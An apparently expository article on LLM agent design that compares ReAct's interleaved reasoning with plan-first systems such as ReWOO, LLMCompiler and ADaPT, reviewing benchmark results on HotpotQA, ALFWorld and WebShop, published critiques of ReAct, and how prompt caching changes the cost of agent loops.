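| 1 | Search for the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation. | search[Colorado orogeny] | It was an episode of mountain building in Colorado. |
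| 2 | Nothing here about the eastern sector, so look that up. | lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains. |
| 3 | Now find the elevation of the High Plains. | search[High Plains] | The name refers to two different regions. |
| 4 | The one in the United States is the right one. | search[High Plains (United States)] | They rise from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet. |
| 5 | That is the answer. | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

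The first thought is a short plan that turns out to be sound, but it doesn't include the name of the area, which the agent learns only from the second observation. Step 4 wasn't in the plan. The agent added it because a search returned the wrong kind of page.

### A household task with four thoughts

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) reprints one of the ALFWorld examples. The task is to find an apple and put it on the side table, in a kitchen with 20 places and appliances.

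1. A thought divides the task in two: find and take an apple, then put it on the side table.
2. A second thought lists the likely places in order: fridge, dining tables, side table, countertop, sink, garbage can.
3. Nine commands check those places in exactly that order, including one to open the fridge. The apple is in the garbage can, the eighth place.
4. A third thought notes that the apple is there and should be taken, and a command takes it.
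5. A fourth thought notes that the apple should now go on the side table, and two commands put it there.

The example has twelve commands and four thoughts. In Yao and colleagues' program, the reply to each thought is simply "OK."

The agent's first two thoughts, written before any command, already form a plan, including a search order. Later thoughts mostly track progress through that plan, and the agent uses observations to decide when to stop searching. ReAct is therefore not the opposite of planning first, at least for household tasks.

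### Results on factual questions

Yao and colleagues gave PaLM six worked examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, a benchmark in which the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. They made the other methods' prompts by removing parts of the ReAct examples, so every prompt contained the same worked questions. Three of the methods use self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over 21 chains of thought.

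| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Vote first, ReAct if the vote is split | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| ReAct first, vote if ReAct gives no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Best trained system | 67.5% | 89.5% |

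On HotpotQA, ReAct alone scored lower than chain of thought and even lower than answering directly. On Google's research blog, Yao and colleagues call it "competitive with" chain of thought on the two benchmarks together, which is fair, because the gap is about as large as the variation between samples of questions. According to *ReAct Prompting*, the code page for the paper, PaLM with ReAct scored 29.4% on 500 randomly chosen HotpotQA questions, the same as the chain-of-thought score in the table.

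On FEVER, ReAct beat chain of thought by 4.6 points. The version that acted without writing thoughts beat chain of thought by 2.6 points, so more than half of the gain came from acting. Two FEVER claims can differ by a small detail that decides the verdict, so looking that detail up helps more there.

The combined methods use a rule to choose between memory and search. One version starts with the vote and switches to ReAct if the most common answer gets less than half the votes, which suggests that the model doesn't know the answer. The other starts with ReAct and falls back on the vote if ReAct hasn't finished after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. Both beat voting alone on both benchmarks, and they matched the 21-chain vote with three to five chains. On HotpotQA, though, most of the improvement over plain ReAct comes from the vote, since adding ReAct to the vote gained 1.7 points.

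### Invented facts against reasoning errors

Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA attempts from each method to see why the methods failed.

| | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | | |
| Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| **Wrong answers** | | |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
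| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Right answer in different words | 29% | 28% |

Hallucination, or invented facts, was involved in 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. This is the same problem with recalled facts as in the pear example. Even with samples of 50, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Nearly half of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including a common pattern in which the model kept repeating its previous thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspected that this repetition came from always choosing the most likely next word. They also suggested that the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation left the model less freedom in how it reasoned. The model also had trouble recovering from useless search results.

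The labels also allow a rough correction of the scores. Excluding answers that rest on invented facts lowers ReAct from 27.4% to 25.8% (27.4 × 0.94) and chain of thought from 29.4% to 25.3% (29.4 × 0.86), which removes chain of thought's lead. More than a quarter of the "wrong" answers from both methods were right but worded differently from the reference. A few reference answers were also out of date. In one case, ReAct was marked wrong for finding the current size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset was created.

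### Fine-tuning on trajectories

Smaller models couldn't learn the format from examples in the prompt. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four basic prompts on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned these models on 3,000 trajectories that had ended in correct answers, and ReAct became the best of the four. With ReAct, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the largest PaLM model.

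Fine-tuning on direct answers or chains of thought worked much worse than fine-tuning on trajectories. Yao and colleagues argue that training on answers or chains of thought teaches a model to memorise facts, some possibly invented, while training on trajectories teaches it how to look facts up, a skill that carries over to new questions.

### Results in the household and the shop

For ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues annotated three training tasks for each of the six task types. Each prompt contains two of the three, in either order, which gives six prompts per type. They ran all six on 134 new games, both with the thoughts and with them removed.

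| Method | Average of six prompts | Best of six prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions without thoughts | about 35% | 45% |
| Prompts in the style of Inner Monologue | 48% | 53% |
| ReAct | 57% | 71% |

The 35% is an estimate. Yao and colleagues report that thoughts raised the success rate by an average of 62% in relative terms, and 57% / 1.62 is about 35%.

The often-quoted 71% is the score of the prompt that did best on the test games, so the average of 57% better predicts how a new prompt would do. ReAct's advantage over acting alone doesn't depend on the choice of prompt, since even its worst prompt scored 48%, above the best prompt without thoughts. A version of GPT-3 trained by OpenAI to follow instructions scored 78.4% with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM.

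ReAct compares less favourably with trained agents than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract's 34-point lead over earlier learning methods is measured against BUTLER, which scored 37%. Yao and colleagues left out a fine-tuned GPT-2 that had solved 95% of tasks in new rooms, because its training covered all task types together.

The Inner Monologue comparison tests whether the content of the thoughts matters. Yao and colleagues rewrote the same examples so that the thoughts could only break down the current goal and name the current sub-goal. Those thoughts never noted that a sub-goal was complete, worked out what came next, or suggested where an object might be. The agent still received every observation, so the 18-point gap between the best prompts of each kind isn't due to a difference in feedback. The rewritten thoughts were also more frequent, so the comparison doesn't isolate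 the effect of content.

The shopping test used WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. In a typical task, the agent has to find and buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140 by searching, opening product pages and choosing options. With one worked example, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 tests, against 30.1% for acting alone. An agent trained on 1,012 human demonstrations scored 29.1%, and human experts scored 59.6%. The thoughts seem to have helped the model connect vague requests to product details, for instance when it judged that a listed size suited a request for a "space-saving" ottoman.

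Yao and colleagues also show a run in which the agent failed a household task because one of its thoughts contained an invented statement. After a person deleted that sentence and added a few hints to a later thought, the agent finished the task. This is only one demonstration, but it is direct evidence that the thoughts could steer the actions that followed. It also shows that thoughts can go wrong even when the agent reads every result.

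### The comparison that was missing

On factual questions, Yao and colleagues tested prompts with neither reasoning nor feedback, with each alone, and with both. On ALFWorld and WebShop, the agent received feedback with every prompt they tested. The 26-point gap on ALFWorld therefore measures how much written thoughts helped an agent that already had feedback. It doesn't measure how much the feedback helped, or whether spreading the thoughts through the task worked better than writing them all at the start.

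The ReAct results alone can't support the claim that interleaving beats planning first, because no baseline on any of the four benchmarks wrote a complete plan and then executed it. Huang and colleagues had published their household planner nine months earlier, but direct comparisons came later. A fixed plan would almost certainly have done badly on ALFWorld, because the objects are hidden. The outcome on HotpotQA is harder to guess, since many of its questions need two independent searches.

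### Moving the thoughts to the start

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed only the worked examples in the ALFWorld prompts, keeping the tasks and the program the same. Bhambri and colleagues published a reviewed and extended version in 2025, with an actions-only baseline and tests on WebShop.

They altered the thoughts in several ways:

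- **Merged:** all the thoughts move to the start of the example, with references to specific finds removed. "Now I find an apple (3)" becomes "Once I find an apple".
- **Anonymised:** the merged thoughts refer only to "the object" and "the desired location".
- **Placebo:** every thought becomes an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step.
- **Reversed:** the sentences within each thought swap places.
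- **Failures:** the example contains two commands that don't work, along with the reply "Nothing happens", and has no thoughts.
- **Explained failures:** the same, with thoughts that explain why the commands failed.

The table gives success rates from the 2025 version. The GPT-3.5 models attempted 134 tasks each, and GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) and Claude 3 Opus attempted 60.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
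|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions without thoughts | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| Standard ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| Merged thoughts | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Anonymised thoughts | 41.0% | 50.7% | 26.6% | 46.6% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Reversed thoughts | 28.3% | 42.5% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Failures | 43.3% | 47.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Explained failures | 41.6% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 30.0% |

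Merging the thoughts raised success by 11 to 19 points for all three OpenAI models and lowered it slightly for Claude. For the models tested on 60 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±13 points, so only the GPT-3.5 Turbo result is clear by itself. Together, the results are no evidence that spreading the thoughts through the task helped these models.

A sample run shows how spreading thoughts through a task can hurt, since each additional thought gives the model another chance to draw a bad conclusion. The task was to put a pencil on a shelf. With the standard prompt, the model found the pencil and reached a shelf, then wrote that the shelf was empty and that it therefore needed another one. It repeated this at shelf after shelf and failed. With merged thoughts, it wrote its plan once, carried it out and succeeded.

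The merged version is still an interleaved agent in that it reads the result of every command before choosing the next. The experiment changes where the reasoning appears but keeps the feedback. It suggests that planning at the start and then acting on feedback can work as well as ReAct, which is unsurprising given that ReAct's own household examples begin with a plan. It provides no evidence for carrying out a plan without feedback.

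### Does the content of the thoughts matter?

Verma and colleagues concluded that the content of the thoughts makes little difference. Their results support this for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did about as well with the placebo as with real thoughts, but not for Claude 3 Opus, the model that did best with standard ReAct. Its success rate fell from 56.6% to 30.0% with either the placebo or explained failures, a drop of 16 tasks out of 60, which is unlikely to be chance.

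The result for GPT-3.5 Instruct is less clear, partly because its baseline changed between the two versions of the paper. In the 2024 version, standard ReAct scored 44.7%, so the placebo looked harmless at 41%. In the 2025 version, standard ReAct scored 50.7%, nearly ten points above the same placebo score.

GPT-4 is the most awkward case for ReAct. It completed 42 of 60 tasks with no thoughts in its examples and only 16 with them. Bhambri and colleagues observed that models write thoughts only if the examples contain them. GPT-4 also completed close to 42 tasks with the "failures" prompt, which has no thoughts either. PaLM, by contrast, had done consistently better with thoughts across six different prompts, so their effect evidently depends on the model.

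It may also depend on the surrounding program. Claude models scored zero with the original prompt because they didn't write commands in the expected form. Opus worked after Bhambri and colleagues added an instruction to give one action at a time and no extra information, though this is an odd requirement in a test of written thoughts. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success to about 1%. GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it wrapped its commands in explanations that the program couldn't read. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect which prompt produced readable commands.

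They also found that after GPT-3.5 Instruct wrote a thought, its next command was invalid 40% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These rates are consistent with the view that the models didn't make good use of their thoughts, but we can't tell from them whether the thoughts caused the errors without matching rates for commands that follow an observation.

### Changing the examples

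Yao and colleagues always used examples of the same task type as the test task, so a model that had to heat something saw two examples of heating. In the 2025 version of their paper, Verma and colleagues report that changing the task type of the examples had much larger effects than any change to the thoughts.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
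| Two of the same type (standard) | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| One of the same type, one of another | 28.3% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| Two of another type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| One of each of the six types | 32.0% | prompt too long | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Same type, with synonyms for objects and places | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Same type, going straight to the object | 20.1% | 39.5% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

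When the prompt's two examples came from another type of task, every model's success rate fell below 7%. Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct succeeds because the examples resemble the test task, and that the models copy from the prompt instead of reasoning.

Part of the collapse has a simpler cause. The prompt doesn't list the commands, so the model can learn them only from the examples. The replacements paired heating tasks with examples of plain moving, cleaning tasks with examples of cooling, and moving tasks with examples of examining something under a lamp. For five of the six types, the examples would normally lack a command that the task requires. Without an example of a command like "heat mug 1 with microwave 1", the model would have to guess its form, and ALFWorld gives no useful feedback on a wrong guess.

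The synonym test also has a flaw. The word substitution seems to have changed parts of other words, so the printed example contains commands such as "oballpointpen refrigerator 1" instead of "open refrigerator 1". GPT-3.5 Turbo may have fallen to 1.6% because it copied that command, rather than because the word "refrigerator" confused it.

A better test of generalisation gave the model examples of moving one object and asked it to move two. The examples showed every command, so the model only had to repeat the procedure, but GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate still fell from 52% to 9%. This is good evidence that an older model could not extend a worked example in an obvious way, and that prompt writers have to supply examples of the right kind.

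However, similarity between the examples and the test tasks can't explain why ReAct beat acting alone in the original paper, because Yao and colleagues built both prompts from the same trajectories. The examples account for much of both scores, but the gap between them comes from the thoughts. Verma and colleagues found that this gap can disappear or reverse with other models.

Bhambri and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from one benchmark. The 2025 version adds WebShop, but no model scored above 9% with any prompt, against 40% for PaLM in the original ReAct paper, and scores that low can't separate good prompts from bad ones. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that, because they chose the shopping instructions at random, the examples may not have resembled the tests. They used only models from 2024 or earlier and steered them only by prompting, so the results don't apply to models trained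 on trajectories, such as Yao and colleagues' fine-tuned versions of PaLM.

### Tests on later models

The original experiments can no longer be repeated exactly because, as Dutta and Hsiao (2024) point out in *Towards Autonomous Agents*, the largest PaLM was never public and OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 version in January 2024. They instead ran the ReAct prompts on eight small open models for 12 hours each. Success on ALFWorld ranged from 8% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to 62% (37 of 59 tasks) for the instruction-trained Gemma 2 with 9 billion. This model is about one-sixtieth the size of PaLM, but its success rate was near the original average of 57%. The models attempted between 29 and 103 tasks in the time available, so the ranking is rough, and Dutta and Hsiao did not test a version without thoughts for comparison.

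The failures resembled those from 2022. Models kept trying to take an object from the wrong place until they ran out of steps, or picked up a hand towel when the task called for a cloth. In one case Gemma kept looking for lettuce in a fridge that had none. Dutta and Hsiao let it write a new plan after each failed attempt, and each time it wrote that it should have taken the lettuce from the fridge.

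Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, repeated the comparison with and without thoughts on 55 tasks per benchmark, using two ordinary models and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each cell gives success with thoughts, then without.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6% / 76.4% | 70.9% / 78.2% | 27.3% / 30.9% |
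| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5% / 83.6% | 70.9% / 87.3% | 30.9% / 32.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6% / 80.0% | 78.2% / 70.9% | 43.6% / 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.1% / 94.5% | 76.4% / 89.1% | 30.9% / 43.6% |
| Average | 87.7% / 83.6% | 74.1% / 81.4% | 33.2% / 36.8% |

Removing the thoughts helped in seven of the twelve comparisons and hurt in five. One task accounts for 1.8 points, so most of these differences are only a few tasks. The large advantage that thoughts gave PaLM on ALFWorld had shrunk to about four points, and on WebShop it had reversed. The two reasoning models reason before each response even when the prompt doesn't call for it, so a ReAct prompt makes them write their reasoning a second time.

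In this table, GPT-4o completed 89% of Zhou and colleagues' tasks with a ReAct prompt, although it scored zero on ALFWorld in the tests behind Bhambri and colleagues' criticism. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, but a gap that large suggests that the difference lies in how the program reads the model's output. The WebShop scores are suspiciously high, well above the 59.6% that human experts managed in the original study, so Zhou and colleagues' sample or scoring was probably easier.

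Zhou and colleagues' results do support Verma and colleagues on the importance of examples. Without worked examples, GPT-4o fell from 89% to 5% on ALFWorld and Llama 3.1 fell from 84% to 11%. The reasoning models fell much less, DeepSeek-R1 from 84% to 64% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 89% to 71%. On HotpotQA, where a model has to learn only three commands, removing the examples made almost no difference to any model's score.

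Strong reasoning didn't guarantee a good agent. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, completed 5% of the ALFWorld tasks. Zhou and colleagues also saw reasoning models write several future steps at once and make up the observations instead of waiting for the environment to reply. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 16% on a test of calling tools correctly, where GPT-4o scored 89%, and they attribute R1's low score to invented results. An agent that makes up its observations gets no feedback from the environment, even if its prompt follows the ReAct format.

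## Why did plan-and-execute agents appear after ReAct?

By early 2023, programmers were routinely building agents on the ReAct loop. LangChain, an open-source library for connecting language models to tools, offered only ReAct-style agents until 10 May 2023, when it added a second type, Plan-and-Execute. Research systems with a separate planner followed in May, November and December, and their designers compared them directly with ReAct. The main complaints were that the loop costs too much on long tasks and that the model running it tends to lose track of the task.

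### Which of the spring 2023 projects planned first?

HuggingGPT wrote a complete plan before acting, unlike AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which appeared at about the same time and are often grouped with it as planning agents.

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song et al., 2023) uses ChatGPT to coordinate specialised models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. ChatGPT first turns the user's request into a list of tasks, each with a number, its inputs and the numbers of the tasks it depends on. For example, if a user supplies a picture and wants a new image of a girl reading a book in the same pose, task 0 detects the pose and task 1 draws the girl, with a placeholder in its inputs for the output of task 0. ChatGPT then chooses a model for each task, and a program runs the models. No tasks are added or removed in response to the results, which ChatGPT uses to write a reply.

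AutoGPT, which Toran Richards uploaded to GitHub on 30 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023), works one step at a time. Its prompt, reprinted in Weng (2023), requires the model to return a thought, its reasoning, a short bulleted plan, self-criticism and a single command from a list of twenty. The model therefore writes a new plan with every command, after reading the last result. This is close to a ReAct loop in which every thought includes a plan.

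BabyAGI falls in between. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, shared the first version on 28 March and released a shorter, 140-line version as open source on 2 April, according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*. As Nakajima describes it, the user supplies an objective and a first task. The program carries out the task at the top of its list, stores the result, has a model add new tasks based on that result, then has a model reorder the list, and repeats. The list holds a whole sequence of tasks at any given moment, which fits LangChain's description in April of BabyAGI as planning a whole sequence at once, but the program revises the list after every task.

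| System | Public from | Written before the first action | What results can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAGI | 28 March | an objective and a first task, from the user | the whole to-do list, after every task |
| AutoGPT | 30 March | a short outline | the outline and the next command, at every step |
| HuggingGPT | March | the complete task list | nothing in the list |
| LangChain's Plan-and-Execute | 10 May | the complete list of steps | the actions within a step, but not the list |

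According to LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023), the change came because prompts were growing quickly as users set more complex objectives and developers added longer instructions to make agents reliable. A month earlier, the company had also noticed that its usual agents sometimes forgot their objective after a few steps, though it called this evidence anecdotal. LangChain took the idea for its plan-and-execute agents from BabyAGI and from Plan-and-Solve, a prompt that asks a model for a plan and a solution in one response.

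In the new class, one model call writes the list of steps and a ReAct-style agent carries out each one, so the plan adds to the ReAct loop instead of replacing it. LangChain admitted that the design needed many more model calls, that nothing revised the plan once execution began, and that it had no benchmark results showing an improvement. It hoped that smaller, cheaper models could handle the shorter jobs.

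### Why a loop's bill grows

An interleaved agent resends its whole record with every call, so the developer pays for all of it each time. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) calculates how quickly the cost grows.

Let F be the number of tokens in the fixed prompt (instructions, examples and question), and s_j the number in step j (thought, action and observation). The first call sends F, the second sends F + s_1, the third sends F + s_1 + s_2, and so on. Over k calls, the program sends F k times and sends step 1 k − 1 times, step 2 k − 2 times, and so on:

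input tokens for a loop = kF + Σ (k − j) s_j, summed over j from 1 to k − 1

If every step has the same length s, this becomes kF + s·k(k − 1)/2.

Planning first needs two large calls. One call writes the plan from the fixed prompt. The other reads the plan and the collected results and writes the answer, using its own instructions of V tokens:

input tokens for planning first = F + V + ks

Take a fixed prompt of 1,500 tokens, five steps of 200 tokens each and a solver prompt of 500 tokens.

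| Call | Loop | Planning first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,700 | 500 + 5 × 200 = 1,500 |
| 3 | 1,900 | – |
| 4 | 2,100 | – |
| 5 | 2,300 | – |
| **Total** | **9,500** | **3,000** |

With ten steps the totals are 24,000 and 4,000 tokens, so the gap widens as tasks get longer. In the five-step example, though, repeats of the fixed prompt make up 7,500 of the loop's 9,500 tokens. The growing history takes up more tokens than the fixed prompt only after 16 steps. At these lengths, shortening the instructions and examples would also achieve much of the saving.

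### ReWOO: a plan with blanks in it

ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", has three parts. The Planner is a language model that writes all the steps at once, each with a tool call and a name for its result, such as #E1 (E is for evidence). The Worker runs the calls in order and replaces each name with the result wherever a later step uses it. The Solver is a final model call that reads the steps and the evidence and answers the question.

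ReAct's example about the Colorado orogeny shows what the names make possible. Xu and colleagues gave ReWOO two tools for HotpotQA, a Wikipedia search and a separate language model, so a plan might look like this:

1. #E1 = Wikipedia[Colorado orogeny]
2. #E2 = LLM[Name the area that the eastern sector extends into, given #E1]
3. #E3 = Wikipedia[#E2]
4. #E4 = LLM[Give the elevation range of that area, given #E3]

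The Planner can write step 3 without the name "High Plains", so a result can change what a later step searches for, but not which steps there are. The plan above has no steps for the look-up and second search that the ReAct agent added when its first results weren't enough, so the models in steps 2 and 4 would have to fill the gaps from memory.

Xu and colleagues tested ReWOO against ReAct on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, using gpt-3.5-turbo and the same six example questions for both. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was correct in meaning, and a stricter measure required an exact match with the reference answer.

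| Method | Tokens per question | Judged right | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 56 | 37.8% | 28.0% |
| Chain of thought | 482 | 41.6% | 22.4% |
| ReAct | 9,795 | 40.8% | 32.2% |
| ReWOO | 1,986 | 42.4% | 30.4% |

The fivefold saving in tokens is real, but the accuracy gain is much less certain. The "4%" in the paper's abstract is a relative gain (42.4 is 3.9% more than 40.8), and the difference of 1.6 points is about the size of the chance variation in a single score. On exact match, ReAct was ahead by 1.8 points. The paper's summary of its six public benchmarks confuses relative and absolute gains. It gives the average gain as 4.4% "absolute", but the accuracy figures in its results table average 58.3% for ReAct and 60.9% for ReWOO, a gain of 2.6 points.

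On three of the six benchmarks, the model did better with no tools at all:

| Benchmark | Best score without tools | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 80.6% | 59.4% | 66.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.4% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Sports questions | 68.0% | 58.6% | 61.3% |

For TriviaQA, Xu and colleagues had removed the reading passages to encourage searching, but the model could evidently answer most of the questions without it. Offering more tools made the results worse. They examined 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools and incorrectly with seven, and in 17 of them it had misused a tool, for example by looking for a celebrity on the restaurant-review site Yelp. Tools did help on questions about the 2023 State of the Union address, which was too recent to be in the model's training data. ReWOO answered 70.2% of these correctly, ReAct 64.8%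 and chain of thought 60.8%.

It is surprising that a system that ignores results until the end could match one that reads them. Xu and colleagues looked for the reason in 100 failed HotpotQA attempts by each system, some with more than one fault:

| Fault | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning went astray | 76 | 51 |
| Search found nothing useful | 20 | 29 |
| Ran out of context window | 18 | 0 |
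| Had the evidence but answered wrongly | 3 | 11 |

When one tool failed, ReAct tended to alternate between its two tools until it reached the model's 4,096-token limit. ReWOO couldn't get stuck this way, but its plans sometimes relied on information that the search didn't return, such as a person's age. ReWOO's advantage thus came partly from a weak model handling feedback badly in a small context window. A better model with a larger context window might not have needed this protection from loops.

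The ReWOO paper also tested both agents with every tool returning "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell by 40.8 points, to zero, while ReWOO's fell by 29.2 points, to 13.2%. The plan prevented a complete collapse, and ReWOO's token use fell slightly while ReAct's rose. But the same model scored 37.8% when it answered the question directly, so neither design coped well with broken tools. Because every tool failed, ReAct's loop also couldn't benefit from trying a different one.

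Separating the planner also let Xu and colleagues train a small model on planning alone, because plans contain no tool results. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 GPT-3.5 plans that had led to correct answers. Used as the Planner, it roughly matched GPT-3.5 on three benchmarks.

ReWOO also acknowledges that its method breaks down in ALFWorld, where a planner that can't observe the environment would have to list every place an object might be.

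### LLMCompiler: running independent steps together

ReWOO runs its steps one after another even when they don't depend on each other. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, December 2023) removed this delay. Its planner, a language model, writes a graph showing which earlier tasks each task needs. To find how much Microsoft's market value must grow to pass Apple's, the planner lists two searches and then a calculation that uses both results. An ordinary program starts each task as soon as its inputs are ready, so the two searches run at the same time. The program can also start the first tasks while the planner is still writing the later ones.

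Kim and colleagues compared the system, LLMCompiler, with ReAct and with a feature that OpenAI had just released, which lets a model request several tool calls in one turn. These are the results with OpenAI's models:

| Questions | System | Accuracy | Time per question | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA comparisons | ReAct | 62.5% | 7.1 s | $5.00 |
| | OpenAI's parallel calls | 62.1% | 4.4 s | $2.66 |
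| | LLMCompiler | 62.0% | 4.0 s | $1.47 |
| Film recommendations | ReAct | 72.5% | 20.5 s | $20.46 |
| | OpenAI's parallel calls | 77.0% | 7.4 s | $6.14 |
| | LLMCompiler | 77.1% | 5.5 s | $3.04 |
| ParallelQA | ReAct | 89.1% | 35.9 s | $480 |
| | OpenAI's parallel calls | 87.3% | 19.3 s | $260 |
| | LLMCompiler | 89.4% | 16.7 s | $103 |

The gains in speed and cost are consistent, but these tasks suit the method. Kim and colleagues used only the HotpotQA questions that compare two things, such as whether two film directors share a nationality, where both searches are clear from the question. The film task needs eight independent look-ups. Kim and colleagues wrote the 113 ParallelQA questions themselves, to test searches followed by arithmetic. Accuracy hardly changed except on the film task, where ReAct often repeated a search or stopped too early. OpenAI's parallel calls, which keep the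 loop and let the model request several independent actions at once, also provided most of the time savings on HotpotQA.

For some problems, the planner can't write a complete graph at the start. In the Game of 24, a player has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and which combinations are worth pursuing depends on what earlier ones produced. LLMCompiler plans one round, runs it, and passes the most promising results back to the planner for the next, so the system is closed loop between rounds. With GPT-4, it solved 75% of 100 games, taking about 84 seconds per game. An earlier method that explored the same possibilities one by one solved 74%, taking 241 seconds per game.

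LLMCompiler also beat ReAct in WebShop, a simulated store. With GPT-3.5, it bought the right product in 48.2% of 500 tests, against 19.8% for ReAct, though it took longer (10.5 seconds against 6.0). Kim and colleagues explain that ReAct tended to choose a product too soon, while LLMCompiler opened all ten or so search results first. The comparison therefore shows the value of looking at more products, and a loop instructed to open every result might have gained as much.

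### ADaPT: plan only after a failure

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, November 2023) argued that an agent working in a loop loses track when its history gets long, while a fixed plan fails as soon as one of its steps is too hard. It is hard to predict which step that will be, because the agent might find a mug in the first place it looks or in the last.

ADaPT starts by giving the whole task to a ReAct-style agent. At the end, the agent writes either "task completed" or "task failed". Only after a failure does a planner split the task into a few sub-tasks, usually three to five, joined by AND (all must succeed) or OR (one is enough). Each sub-task goes through the same procedure, up to a set depth. To put a clean mug on a desk, for instance:

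1. The agent tries the whole task and fails.
2. The planner splits it: find a mug AND clean it AND put it on the desk.
3. The agent tries to find a mug and fails again.
4. The planner splits that step: look on the countertop OR look in the cabinet.
5. The agent finds the mug, and the program moves on to the cleaning step.

Prasad and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld, WebShop and TextCraft, a text game they built in which players craft objects from ingredients that may also need crafting. Every method used the same agent to act. One comparison method, Reflexion, retries the entire task after a failure, using written notes on what went wrong.

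| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Plan first, then run each step | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Reflexion | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

The second row comes closest to directly comparing planning first with interleaving, since the same agent acts in both cases. Planning made no overall difference in the household tasks, helped in the crafting game, where a recipe lists what the player needs, and hurt performance in the shopping tasks. But the agent still read the result of every action while carrying out each step, so these figures compare an interleaved loop with and without a fixed plan to follow.

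ADaPT's lead on ALFWorld and TextCraft is too large to be chance. Its 12-point lead over ReAct on WebShop is less certain because it comes from only 100 tasks. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gains, because Reflexion and a plain retry used a similar number of model calls and gained less. ADaPT depends on the agent's judgement of whether it has succeeded. Prasad and colleagues found that this judgement closely matched the true outcome in their environments, but they warn that models may judge themselves less reliably elsewhere.

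### What prompt caching does to the cost argument

The formulas above assume that providers bill every repeated token at full price. In 2024, the main providers began to discount repeated tokens through prompt caching, which stores the computation for the opening part of a prompt and reuses it if the next request begins with exactly the same text. This suits a loop, because each call sends the previous prompt with new text added at the end.

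Discounts on repeated input have grown. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* announced 50% off, and its later *Prompt Caching 201* reported savings of up to 90%. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* introduced reads of stored text at 10% of the normal input price. According to Anthropic's current guide, *Prompt caching*, reads now cost 2.5% on models including Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.1, 5% on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 10% on the rest. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price to store it for an hour. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the normal price to store text on GPT-5.6 and later models, and keeps it for 30 minutes by default.

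In the five-step example, 2,300 of the loop's 9,500 tokens are new (the 1,500-token fixed prompt and four steps of 200), and the other 7,200 are repeats. If r is the price of a read as a fraction of the normal price, the loop costs as much as

2,300 × 1.25 + 7,200 × r

full-price tokens. Planning first has nothing to reuse within the task, because the planner and the solver receive different prompts, so it still costs 3,000.

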